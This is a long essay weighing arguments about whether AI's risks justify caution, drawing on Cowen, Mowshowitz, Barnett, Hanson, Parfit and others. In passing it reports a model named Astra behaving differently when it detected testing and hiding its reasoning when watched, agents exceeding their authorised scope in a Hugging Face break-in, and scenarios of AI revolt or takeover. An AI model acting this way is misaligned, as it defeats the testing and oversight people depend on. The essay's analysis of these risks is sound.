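Mowshowitz agrees with Cowen about nearly every technology of the past 10,000 years, and thinks that most of the technologies people suppressed were good too. But he denies that their effects were unforeseeable, because whether people can foresee an effect depends on how much detail we ask for. He imagines someone predicting, when people first used fire, that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth, and destroy much that other animals value. This forecast leaves out almost everything in history but is still correct. He adds that in the Greek myth of Prometheus, as he learned it, the gods forbade humans fire because it would let them displace the gods. The Greeks told this myth long after people had tamed fire, so it doesn't show that anyone foresaw the effects, only that the forecast needs no special knowledge.

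Mowshowitz's forecast for AI is about as broad. He expects that if people build something more intelligent and faster than themselves, which can copy itself and has a goal, it will by default take control of the future. He also thinks most of what could follow would be terrible for humans. He says this does not depend on any one story, so calling each story unlikely does not refute it. But to defend the second claim, he points out that most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, would be worthless by human standards. That is also an argument from counting. Companies do not pick minds at random from all possible ones, so the share of possible minds that are bad does not determine how likely companies are to build a bad one.

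A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply drew a more useful distinction, arguing that Cowen uses the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about its immediate ones. An engineer can reasonably say that a certain reactor design might melt down. In the 1950s no one could have described what nuclear power would do to German party politics, but Soviet engineers knew before the Chernobyl accident of 1986 that reactors of that type could become unstable when the cooling water boiled. The two kinds of prediction need different knowledge, so failure at one is not evidence of failure at the other.

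Some fears about AI concern faults of this kind. Worries that a training method will produce systems that cheat or break out of test environments are claims about a machine, and researchers can check such claims. Cowen's exception for short-term forecasts covers them. In 2023 the exception mattered little, because most of the feared events seemed years away. Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within six to 12 months may be wrong, but it is a short-term forecast, so Cowen's agnosticism gives no reason to reject it.

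The reactor comparison is limited because nuclear engineers have a tested theory of how a chain reaction behaves, and nobody has an equally good theory of what an AI system will try to do. Whether a misbehaving model would kill everyone also depends on how companies, armies and governments react, which is as hard to foresee as Cowen says. He therefore has a better case against confident predictions of extinction than against warnings of a dangerous fault.

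Engineers usually treat uncertainty about a fault as a reason to wait. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Luisa Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model Astra. In around half of cases, the model detected that researchers were testing it, so it might have behaved well only because of the tests. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Few people would accept the unpredictability of past revolutions, such as the printing press, as a defence of that decision.

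If Cowen is right about prediction, he should be agnostic about AI's benefits too. He says that AI's good effects will considerably outweigh its bad ones, that AI can help with other existential risks, and that it might prolong American dominance. These are medium-term forecasts about society, which he says nobody can make well. He could reply that past technologies usually brought large benefits. But then he is using a base rate to predict the good effects, and advocates of caution can ask why they can't use evidence to predict the bad ones.

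Cowen's explanation of pessimism is somewhat stronger. He mocks "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories", and long arguments are indeed fragile. If an argument needs nine independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that they all hold is 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 13%. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of doom, but not to relax, since a 13% chance of extinction would be enormous and a story in which all goes well has many steps too. Cowen also says that destruction is easier than creation, not just easier to describe. If so, people who grow more worried as they think longer may be recognizing a real danger.

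Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, doubts Cowen's agnosticism because of its track record. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he recalls that about a year earlier Holden Karnofsky had suggested that human-level AI might come soon, and Cowen had answered that such forecasts made his head hurt. Progress then came quickly, and Cowen changed his mind. Many of those who had expected this progress, including the founders of Anthropic, were also worried about controlling AI. This is good evidence that some people can forecast what AI systems will be able to do. It is weaker evidence that they can forecast whether the systems will get out of control, because they had not yet been tested on that question.

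### Is standing still the alternative?

Because Cowen declines to put odds on extinction, most of his practical argument rests on his claim that the calm is ending anyway. He could mean that wars and other upheavals will come with or without AI. That is plausible, but expecting other upheavals is no reason to add one from AI. He could also mean that nobody can stop AI, which he called his critical point in his reply to Alexander. He argued that language models were popular consumer products with valuable business and military uses, that several institutions already had them, and that officials in Washington showed remarkably little panic. If nobody can stop AI, the earlier *p* and *q* would be equal, or *q* would be larger if China built AI less safely. Both claims concern what people can do about AI, so the danger could be enormous even if both were true.

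Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He thinks the United States must stay ahead of China, and that a six-month pause in 2023 would have achieved little. But he thinks Cowen offers a false choice between standing still and plunging ahead. He remembers the German health minister saying around 8 March 2020 that there was no need to act on Covid because it was nothing to worry about, and two days later that there was nothing to do because it was inevitable. The virus was in some sense inevitable, but governments could still speed up vaccines and encourage masks. For AI, he proposed a billion-dollar effort on alignment and independent auditors who would test each powerful new model before its release.

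He also responds to Cowen's request for historical reasoning with an example from the early Cold War, when, he writes, stray geese nearly set off nuclear warning systems. People didn't need to predict the course of the Cold War to want reliable control over the warheads, and he wants the same control over AI, which he expects to be a more powerful weapon. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years. So a person can share Cowen's optimism, his worry about China and his distrust of detailed scenarios and still want developers to meet conditions first.

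Mowshowitz answered the plane example similarly. If everyone on Earth would eventually have to board some plane, he said, he would work on airplane safety. He did not claim that anyone could prevent the next model, and he granted that racing China might be the least bad option. In that case, he said, people should race "with heavy hearts" and stop pretending that a risk nobody can calculate is almost zero.

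Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people would go on using the present ones, which could still transform science and medicine. This answers Cowen's question about what people would get in return for a slowdown. They would get the benefits of existing AI, but not those of its successors.

Events since 2023 give mixed support to the claim that AI is unstoppable. Cowen was wrong to expect Washington to stay so calm, since the government halted Claude Fable in June 2026 and members of Congress now want to ban superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back work on new models, but these delays lasted weeks or months. Rodriguez explains that companies seldom go further alone because each week of waiting lets rivals take customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to let it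 loosen its safeguards if a rival launched a dangerous system that lacked them. Cowen's doubts about voluntary restraint have held up well, but they do not show that a government would be unable to impose restraint.

Some supporters of rapid progress see uncertainty as a reason to prepare. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, acknowledge substantial uncertainty about whether AI will soon automate its own development and how dangerous that would be. They want the government to take steps now that would have little downside if the fears prove overblown and would let the government slow AI down if they prove justified. Cowen's argument gives no reason to reject such preparations, because they do not depend on any forecast of what AI will do.

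### Cowen's position since 2023

Cowen has not given up the argument. He told readers of The Free Press that when a friend asked him in 2026 what could stop AI or significantly slow it down, he answered "Not much". He argued that even a burst financial bubble would leave AI's foundations in place, just as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. He still expects great disruption. In 2023 he thought it would fall hardest on the "chattering classes", and in May 2026 he told Fortune that the likely losers were Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners.

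His forecasts have since become more definite. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the description of a talk in which Cowen expects AI to raise annual growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks, and not to cause mass unemployment. After 50 years, the economy would be about 28% larger than it would otherwise have been, which is a modest effect for a technology he compared with fire. This is still a medium-term forecast of a radical technology's effects. If Cowen can rule out much faster growth by thinking about bottlenecks, other people can argue about control in the same way.

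Cowen also says that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe should bet on falling share prices. They could, for example, buy put options, which give the holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price and so gain value when the market falls. He regards this as a hedge, and suspects that people who refuse to buy one do not fully believe their own warnings. His challenge goes back to at least November 2024, when the blog Model Thinking discussed it in a post that Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) later reprinted.

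The journalist Tom Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. He objected that betting against the market would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen quoted him in *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) and replied that if markets are bad at pricing distant risks, that is all the more reason to buy the puts. Cowen's reply works for a catastrophe that people can see coming, because prices would fall while there was still time to collect. Someone who expects a sudden takeover after years of boom would pay for one option after another and never profit.

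People who fear AI have mostly bet on its commercial success. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Matthew Yglesias (2026) says that the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off well. Such bets test whether AI will become powerful, which the worried and the enthusiasts both expect, but not whether it will be dangerous. A successful bet against AI would not test that either. When Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that Aschenbrenner founded, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026, whoever took the other side of its trades made money, but their profit was not evidence about the risk of extinction.

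Cowen might still say that investors as a group know more than any blogger, and that their calm is some evidence of safety. For dangers such as hacking it probably is, and shares in the security firm CrowdStrike more than doubled in six months as fears of AI attacks grew. But if nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI, investors can't either, so high share prices are no evidence that the world is safe.

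## The argument that technology has always ended somebody's world

Hanson and Cowen both see little reason to expect a catastrophe from AI. Matthew Barnett also thinks extinction unlikely, but his argument depends less on that. In a 2026 essay, he accepts that AI threatens the world people know, but replies that major technologies have always threatened somebody's world. He is glad that his ancestors gave up their world for progress, and he thinks people today should do the same.

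### Pausing electricity in 1880

Many people who want to pause AI say they favour technology and economic growth but make an exception for AI because its risks are unique. Barnett expects this position to lose credibility as AI accounts for more of the economy's growth. In simple growth models, AI that can replace human labour raises growth rates about tenfold or more. Nearly all new technology and gains in living standards would then come from AI, so stopping it would be like stopping technology itself. He compares a pause today with a pause on electricity in 1880, since electricity was a single technology that most later ones needed.

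In terms of the earlier inequality, Barnett is saying that *D*, the loss from delay, is very large. That is more convincing if the delay is a ban than if it is a pause. If the world had stopped work on electricity in 1880 and resumed two years later, people in 1900 might have had roughly the power stations of 1898. They would have lost something, but far less than if they had never had electricity.

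The objectors also disagree about how much growth is at stake. If Cowen's modest forecast is right, most growth would continue without AI. One commenter on Barnett's essay expects AI to add much more, but thinks a pause would lose little of it. Even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, he wrote, growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as companies used existing models in robots and elsewhere. Barnett answered that most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of AI chips, which companies also need to train robots. He granted that robotics would slow less than language models, because a shortage of data holds it back more than a shortage of chips.

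The growth models also make it harder for Barnett to show that AI's risks are not fundamentally new. No earlier invention could replace human labour in general. If AI can, it is exceptional in one important way, and its dangers may be exceptional too.

### The end of the hunter-gatherers' world

People who urge caution often say that AI is the first technology, apart perhaps from nuclear weapons, that could end the human species. Barnett accepts that human extinction is a new risk but denies that the end of the world is a new one. The species seems like the whole world to people today, but hunter-gatherers may have seen their tribe and its way of life that way, and farming threatened everything that mattered to them. They had good reason to fear it, since war, slavery and population replacement wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures. But humanity continued, and Barnett concludes that the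 world, in a more inclusive sense, did not end.

He thinks the same will be true of AI. Developers are creating a new kind of thinking being, and he expects most future friendships, discoveries and acts of kindness to take place among digital people. Someone who then insisted that only the human species mattered would sound like someone who insisted that only a single tribe mattered.

Barnett cares what happens to humans. He predicts that people and AIs will live together peacefully, welcomes efforts to make this more likely, and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AIs turned violent. In the discussion below the essay, he called the risk of human extinction small but credible, and said that extinction would be very bad but would not destroy all value in the universe. When he revised the essay, he also softened his claim that the boundary around the human species is arbitrary, saying instead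 that it may one day feel arbitrary.

Barnett is right that beings other than humans could matter. But people who begin to care about foreigners do not stop caring about their neighbours, and someone who cares about AIs still has eight billion humans to care about. Anyone with such inclusive concern would also condemn the farmers who massacred hunter-gatherers. So Barnett's comparison can reduce *L*, the loss from a catastrophe, but it cannot make the loss small. Suppose flourishing AIs would preserve half of what human extinction would otherwise destroy. In the earlier example, a two-year delay was worthwhile only if the catastrophe was more than 20 times as bad as the delay. Now extinction without such successors would have to be more than 40 times as bad as the delay, and most people would think it is.

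Even this reduction assumes that AIs will have experiences. Barnett writes of their joy and relationships, but nobody has shown that an AI system can feel anything. If the successors felt nothing, human extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the prosperity.

### Who made the trade?

One reader objected that the people who took up farming expected that they and their children would eat the bread, and that they would probably have refused if they had known that planting crops would lead to invasion and replacement. Barnett agreed that they understood their situation less well than people today understand theirs. He still thinks the trade was good in hindsight, and rejects the writer Jared Diamond's view that farming was the worst mistake in human history. But it may take a long time before anyone can look back on such a change as good, since according to *If AI is normal technology, history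 is not reassuring*, the immediate harms of large technological changes can last for generations.

Another reader pointed out that most hunter-gatherers never made the trade. They kept hunting and gathering until farming peoples outnumbered them and then killed or outcompeted them. Barnett replied that most of humanity is not developing AI either, so only a few people are deciding whether to make the trade.

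This reply preserves the analogy but weakens Barnett's conclusion. If a few people decided in both cases and others bore much of the loss, then "our ancestors took the trade" is misleading. Barnett's analogy also puts people today in the place of the hunter-gatherers whose world is about to end, yet he asks them to judge the change as the farmers' descendants, who inherited the benefits. A hunter-gatherer who understood what was coming would have had good reason to resist it, and the peoples who disappeared left no descendants to judge whether it was worth it.

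### AIs as descendants

Hanson gives people a different reason to accept being replaced by AIs, which is that the AIs will be their children. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he urged people to free their artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what to become. In 2026 he wrote that people should treat AIs as descendants rather than as rivals living beside them, and should expect them to be different, to disagree and to win conflicts. He argued that AIs inherit human values, including some respect for ancestors, because developers train them on human writing.

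Hanson has also argued that people could do well even after a mild AI revolt, in which AIs freed themselves from their owners but left other property alone. Because AIs are easy to copy, competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them. Owning an AI would then be worth little more than hiring one, and people who owned land or shares could live comfortably. This is a reasonable point about the end of AI slavery, but it assumes that the AIs would respect every other kind of property.

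Thinking of AIs as children makes some changes easier to accept. Parents expect their children to outlive them and to hold opinions they dislike. But they do not expect their children to kill them, and if they did, being related would be little comfort. The comparison can also support caution. One of Hanson's readers agreed that AIs will be our descendants and said he cared more about the survival of intelligence than about his own genes. But he added that people don't let children drive until they are mature enough to do it safely, and AIs may need some time too.

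A second reader doubted that AIs would be the descendants of more than a few people. He asked how most people would feel if a single family from another culture were to produce all of Earth's descendants. Hanson could reply that AIs learn from the writing of millions of people. But a handful of companies decide which behaviours in that writing to encourage, so most people have much less influence over AIs than over their own children.

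Not every possible successor would be worth having. A critic of Barnett imagined AIs that killed everyone and turned them into paperclips, a stock example of a worthless goal. Even if the AIs enjoyed the paperclips, he wrote, the killing would be an unprecedented moral catastrophe and would show that they were not worthy successors. The podcast The Trajectory has run a series of interviews about which kinds of posthuman minds would deserve to steer the future. One guest, Hanson, argued that humanity is losing its ability to adapt. Without a drastic change of course, he expects the present world order to collapse and a more adaptive successor to replace it. If he is right, refusing to build AI would not preserve the civilisation that people want to protect, though a successor's ability to survive would not by itself make it worthy.

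Barnett could reply that farming peoples also killed the people they replaced, and that nearly everyone whose life we now value is descended from those farmers. Both claims are true, but they don't show that the killing was justified.

### Why nobody now alive can regret farming for their own sake

One problem with judging the past by how glad we are of it is that a different past would have produced different people. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit started from the fact that who is born depends on when people conceive. If your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have been somebody else. Small events can therefore change who exists. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early, which Parfit says affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. Over time, the effects of a large change spread to everyone.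 He asks how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

Farming changed human life much more than railways did, so we can be confident that nobody now alive would have existed without it. Barnett's alternative to a history with farming was therefore never being born, not living as a hunter-gatherer. This makes his gladness easy to understand, but it also means he could have been just as glad of a much worse history, provided it led to his birth and his life was worth living.

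Parfit was mainly concerned with what this implies for choices about the future. In one of his examples, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. We can assume that those people would have existed anyway, so his failure was worse for them. In the other example, a community chooses a risky energy policy because it will raise living standards for two centuries, after which the policy causes a similar catastrophe. The victims have lives worth living and would never have been born under a safer policy, so the risky policy was not worse for them or for anyone else.

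This is the non-identity problem. Most people feel that the risky policy was wrong, but it is hard to say why if it was worse for nobody. Parfit thought the objection to the policy was probably as strong as the objection to the technician's laziness. To explain this, he suggested that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than those who might have lived instead. He admitted that this principle was unfamiliar and that he could not yet fully defend it. Philosophers still disagree about the solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains. Some accept that such choices are not wrong, some count total wellbeing regardless of whose it is, and others argue that a choice can wrong people without leaving them worse off.

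We can judge the main danger from AI without solving the non-identity problem, which concerns only the complaints of people born later. A catastrophe in the next few years would mostly kill people who are already alive. They exist whatever companies decide now, so the catastrophe would be worse for them in the ordinary sense, as the leak was for the technician's victims. The same is true of hunter-gatherers who were alive when farmers arrived to take their land.

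The possibility of waiting matters for the digital people whom Barnett hopes for. Parfit compares two 14-year-old girls who each have a baby and give it a poor start in life. The first could have waited and had a different child later, with a better start. The second knows that an illness will soon make her sterile, so this is the only child she can have. Parfit thinks we can criticise the first girl but not the second, although the effects on the two babies are the same. Humanity would be like the second girl if it had to build AI now or never, but if it could pause, it would be like the first, able to have successors with a better start. Someone who cares about digital people for their own sake should therefore want to know whether waiting would produce better ones.

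### Being glad that something wrong happened

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace has studied how people can be glad of a past that contained terrible wrongs. Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, a summary of his book, defines affirming something in the past as preferring that it had not been otherwise. If we love someone, we affirm that person's existence, which commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for it. A young mother who loves her child cannot wish, on balance, that she had waited to have children. But Wallace denies that this makes her decision right. If it was unjustified when she made it, it remains unjustified however much she loves the child.

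Marta, an imaginary woman, has grandparents who met in a refugee camp after fleeing a pointless war. Without the war they would have stayed in different towns, and neither Marta nor her daughter would have been born. On Wallace's account, Marta's love for her daughter commits her to affirming the war. She can still grieve for the dead and wish her grandparents had met at a dance instead, though she knows that without the war they would not have met.

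None of this justifies the general's decision to start the war. He had no good reason for it, and Marta's birth two generations later did not give him one. Thomas Nagel describes a simpler case in *The View from Here*, his review of Wallace's book in the London Review of Books. A friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, and the plane you miss crashes, killing everyone on board. You cannot regret that he let you down, but he should still have kept his promise.

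Suppose Marta becomes defence minister and has to decide whether to start another pointless war. The war would fill new refugee camps, some of the people in them would marry, and in 60 years their grandchildren would be as glad to exist as she is. Nobody would regard this as a reason to start the war. If she keeps the peace, other couples will meet, and their grandchildren will be glad to exist too.

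Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why expecting to be glad of a choice is only sometimes a good guide to making it. If she works on a paper tonight instead of going to the cinema, she will be glad tomorrow, which is a sign that working is the better choice. A 14-year-old who has a baby will also be glad later, but only because she will love a child whom she does not love yet. Harman therefore rejects the principle that you should have a preference now if you expect to reasonably have it later, when you will be at least as well placed to judge. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, but what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, and our choices can change that.

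People are glad of farming for both kinds of reason. Someone may be glad because her family would not exist without it, which is how Marta feels about the war. She may also value modern medicine, books or cities. Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, says that valuing things such as Newton's science or the splendours of Venice is compatible with deep ambivalence about the history that produced them. Similarly, we can admire firefighters for a rescue without being glad that there was a fire. So a person can value what farming made possible without approving of the massacres. The benefits are still evidence that farming did a great deal of good, but we have to weigh that good against what other people lost, and being glad to exist should not count for either side.

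Nagel doubts that love commits us to affirming so much. If it did, someone whose parents met because of the Second World War might have to affirm the Holocaust, a conclusion Nagel finds extravagant. He proposes a "statute of limitations" under which we can take much of the distant past as given. Wallace concedes that he cannot show that this detachment is incoherent, though he thinks few people who love someone feel it. If Nagel is right, Barnett can be glad to be alive without taking any view of prehistoric wars. Even if Barnett is unable to regret those wars, as Wallace's view may imply, they could still have been wrong.

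### When those who stand to lose can object

The hunter-gatherers whom farmers displaced died long ago, so nobody can ask them what they think. Wallace's discussion of the painter Gauguin suggests why this matters. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a Gauguin who abandons his family, goes to Tahiti and produces the work that gives his life meaning. Williams thought that success would justify the decision, at least for the painter himself. Wallace disagrees because the family still exists and still has a claim against Gauguin, who ought to feel torn about what he did, however good the paintings are. The young mother's case is different because the person she wronged is her child, who is glad to have been born.

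Like Gauguin's family, most of the people AI might harm are already alive, and many of them can object in advance. Parfit describes a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient's sight but leaves a scar on her face. The surgeon may operate without her consent because he cannot ask for it and knows that the operation will not be worse for her. Parfit says that we do not infringe the autonomy of future people either, since we cannot consult them. If the patient were awake and refused, the surgeon would have to stop, even if he expected her to thank him later.

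It would be especially risky to justify a decision by the later thanks of people whom the decision will shape. Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells a story about a clown whose father broke his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. In old age, the clown blessed his father for it. Howard thinks the father was obviously wrong, even if he could have predicted his son's approval. She argues that what people will think later can help justify a decision, but only if we also consider what they would have thought under each alternative. The boy might have been just as content with unbroken legs and another trade. AI makes this problem worse, because a company could train a model to approve of whatever the company had done to create it.

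Objectors can fairly reply that no society gives everyone a veto. Hand-loom weavers saw what power looms would do to them and protested, but requiring their consent would have kept cloth expensive for everyone else. Requiring everyone's consent would also rule out a pause, because patients waiting for new treatments would object. Hanson claims that earlier generations would have voted against most of the changes that followed, which suggests that even requiring majority consent might have stopped a lot of progress.

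So the existence of objectors cannot decide the matter alone, and what they stand to lose also matters. A government can compensate a weaver who loses his livelihood, though governments often didn't, but it cannot compensate people who have died. It can also give objectors a say without giving each of them a veto, for example through a law that sets conditions on developers. If voters understood the danger and still chose to go ahead, they would be making something like the trade that Barnett describes. But they could make it only for themselves, and a catastrophe would also reach people in other countries who had no vote.

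## The case for caution: how AI may differ from earlier technologies

Hanson, Cowen and Barnett all treat AI as one more big change in a long series. Most people who favor caution reject that comparison because they think AI systems have, or will soon have, dangerous features that steam engines and printing presses lacked. They seldom reject it because a future with AI sounds strange.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives some evidence about why people signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, nearly all early signatories, and heard from 37. Hardly any expected the pause to happen, and most did not expect an apocalypse. They worried about how fast companies were moving, and about harms such as manipulation, lost jobs and concentrated power. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed although he disagreed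 with almost every line. This was a student project with a small sample, and the people who replied may not be typical of those who signed.

Another signatory, Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, gave a reason that underlies much of the case for caution. Software developers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it. With AI, he said, there may be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". If he is right, people cannot make AI safe by learning from accidents, as they did with most earlier technologies.

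### What might be new about AI

We learn very little about a danger from finding it in a novel, because novelists imagine many things that never happen and a few that do. Critics often dismiss fears about AI as science fiction, and in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer them with the example of H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Wells got the details wrong, since his bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once. But when Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about such bombs in 1939, he would have been foolish to ignore them because a novelist had the idea first. The example doesn't show that AI is dangerous. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the claims that AIs will have goals of their own and will think much faster than people.

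Here, a machine pursues a goal if it picks actions that lead towards some result and tries others when something blocks it. A power loom can crush a worker's hand, but it does not look for a way around the guard rail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AIs to look for ways around such obstacles, in pursuit of goals that differ from their makers' goals. In 2026, AI companies reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, as in the Hugging Face break-in. So AI systems can already pursue a goal by means that nobody approved. This does not show that they have lasting goals of their own, because the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test that people had set them.

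AI may also replace human judgement as well as human labour. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* criticises charities that plan to hire skilled campaigners and policy experts for a world with general AI, on the grounds that such an AI would be better at both jobs. This matters for safety because people used their own judgement to correct the harms of earlier machines. Factory inspectors, for example, judged for themselves whether a power loom was safe. If AIs come to do most of the inspecting, advising and drafting of laws, a fault that many of them share could also affect the people and institutions that are supposed to notice it. One reader of the piece found its picture of the future too confident, writing that someone in 1965 would have been puzzled by a future with immensely powerful pocket computers in which nobody had travelled beyond the Moon.

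Speed would make correction even harder. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human brains have stayed much the same throughout history while people's tools improved. They expect many other things to change very quickly once people and AIs can improve the thinking machinery itself. At the hundredfold speed that Kokotajlo imagines, an AI could do two centuries of thinking while a legislature spent two years passing a law. Not everything would speed up this much, since a drug trial would still take as long as patients take to recover or fall ill. But planning, persuading and writing software, the activities that most worry the cautious, involve few such delays.

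Finally, harm from AI might reach everyone at once. The mathematician John von Neumann worried about something similar in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Nielsen (2024) quotes at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. Von Neumann was thinking mainly of nuclear weapons and attempts to control the climate. He argued that people used to absorb the effects of faster technology by spreading its operations over a larger area, but no longer could because the effects had begun to cover the whole Earth. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and did not conclude that people should stop. He hoped that humanity would come through, as it had come through earlier tests. Humanity has now lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, which supports his hope a little. This is weaker evidence about AI, because AI might be able to make plans and nuclear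 weapons cannot.

Nielsen adds a danger that does not depend on AIs having goals. A "recipe for ruin" is his term for a simple, inexpensive set of instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably discover some eventually, and that superintelligence would speed up their discovery. An AI that obeyed its users perfectly would then be dangerous if used by a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly everyone.

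He leaves out the detailed argument for this, which he says would be far longer than the rest of his essay. He suspects that people's views depend on their training, since physicists and chemists have a sense of how much is still to be discovered in matter and many economists do not. He also explains why detailed arguments are hard to find. If someone today can fully describe a route to catastrophe, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, and people who know of dangerous methods are reluctant to publish them. This partly answers Hanson's demand for concrete reasons, but the same explanations could be given if there were no danger, so they don't substitute for the missing evidence.

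### Which past cases are comparable?

Hanson replies that nearly every big change was new in some respect. Advocates of caution can agree, because their case depends on AI's new features disabling the means by which earlier societies recovered from their mistakes, not on AI being newer than electricity was.

When steamboat boilers exploded in nineteenth-century America, each explosion killed only people on or near one boat, and engineers could examine the wreck. Congress took years to pass effective inspection laws, but boats did not become much more dangerous in the meantime. AI could advance too quickly to allow that much time, and a worldwide catastrophe would leave no one unharmed to learn from it. An AI system with goals might also resist investigation, which boilers could not do.

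Electricity was new in many ways, but people could cut the power and replace bad wiring, so by this standard its novelty gave little reason for exceptional caution. Nuclear weapons gave much more reason, since nobody could count on recovering from an all-out nuclear war, and governments have treated them as exceptional. Whether AI is more like electricity or nuclear weapons in this respect depends on what AI systems can do. People have recovered from every AI accident so far, so advocates of caution have to argue that this will change.

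It is tempting to avoid that argument by counting. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past frequency. If the event happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose the trials are technological revolutions and the event is human extinction, so *s* = 0. If we count three great revolutions (farming, industry and computing), the chance of extinction from the next one is 1/5. If we count a hundred major inventions instead, the chance is 1/102, or slightly under 1%. The two estimates differ only because we divided the same history differently.

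Neither figure is an estimate of the risk from AI. To derive the rule, Laplace assumed that before the first trial every possible value of the chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. With no trials at all, the rule therefore gives 1/2. Someone who applied it before the first of the hundred inventions would have given that invention an even chance of wiping out humanity, and would have put the chance of surviving all hundred at

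1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 100/101 = 1/101.

The calculation behind the 1/5 figure starts from a level of risk that nobody had reason to expect from the plough. The figure is high mostly because three cases are too few to outweigh that starting point.

The rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of ending in extinction, which is plainly untrue of the zip fastener and the hydrogen bomb. Laplace's rule would give a 93% chance of extinction (13/14) if we applied it to Scott Alexander's rival list of a dozen or so human species, each of which disappeared after a cleverer one arose. Counting was meant to show us which of these cases AI resembles, but we have to decide that before we can choose among 1%, 20% and 93%.

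People who argue for caution can also misuse history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about how technology changes over the long term, rather than about AI itself. Their example is the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His mistake is a good reason to distrust any case that rests mainly on extending a curve, though it does not show that today's forecasts are wrong, since forecasters can now measure AI systems directly. Fisher and Severini also warn that people who believe a transformation is imminent have a reason to race for it. Advocates of caution who tell governments that AI will soon be overwhelmingly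 powerful may therefore encourage the race they want to prevent.

### Does survival bias the record?

The earlier calculation with a hundred big changes came with a warning that nobody would be here to count an extinction. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can collect the evidence. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who use Earth's past to estimate how often natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes occur will underestimate the frequency of the deadliest kinds.

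Suppose, for example, that huge asteroids hit 50 of 100 inhabited planets, and that nine out of ten impacts kill everyone on the planet. Inhabitants survive on the 50 planets that weren't hit and on five that were. If the survivors look for craters, they will find them on only five of these 55 planets. They may conclude that the chance of an impact is about 9%, when it was really 50%.

If the same thing is true of inventions, our clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. But in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that this bias exists. The disagreement is about whether people should take their own survival for granted or count it as evidence. Suppose you live on a planet without a crater and do not know whether the chance of an impact was 50% or 1%. The chance that you would be alive with no crater is 50% in the first case and 99% in the second,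 so your situation favours the lower figure by about two to one. If you take your survival for granted, however, the chances of finding no crater become 91% and 99.9%, so its absence is almost no evidence for either figure.

The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example supports counting survival as evidence. A prisoner faces many expert marksmen, all of whom miss. His survival gives him excellent reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. Similarly, our survival is some evidence that inventing things has not been extremely dangerous.

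If this is right, the record needs no correction for survival, and the warning attached to the earlier calculation was unnecessary. That helps the objectors slightly, although the record is still too short to rule out a small risk. Either way, survivors can still see accidents that killed only some people and narrowly avoided disasters. These are better evidence than survival alone, because they show how things go wrong and what kept them from getting worse.

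### AI as normal technology

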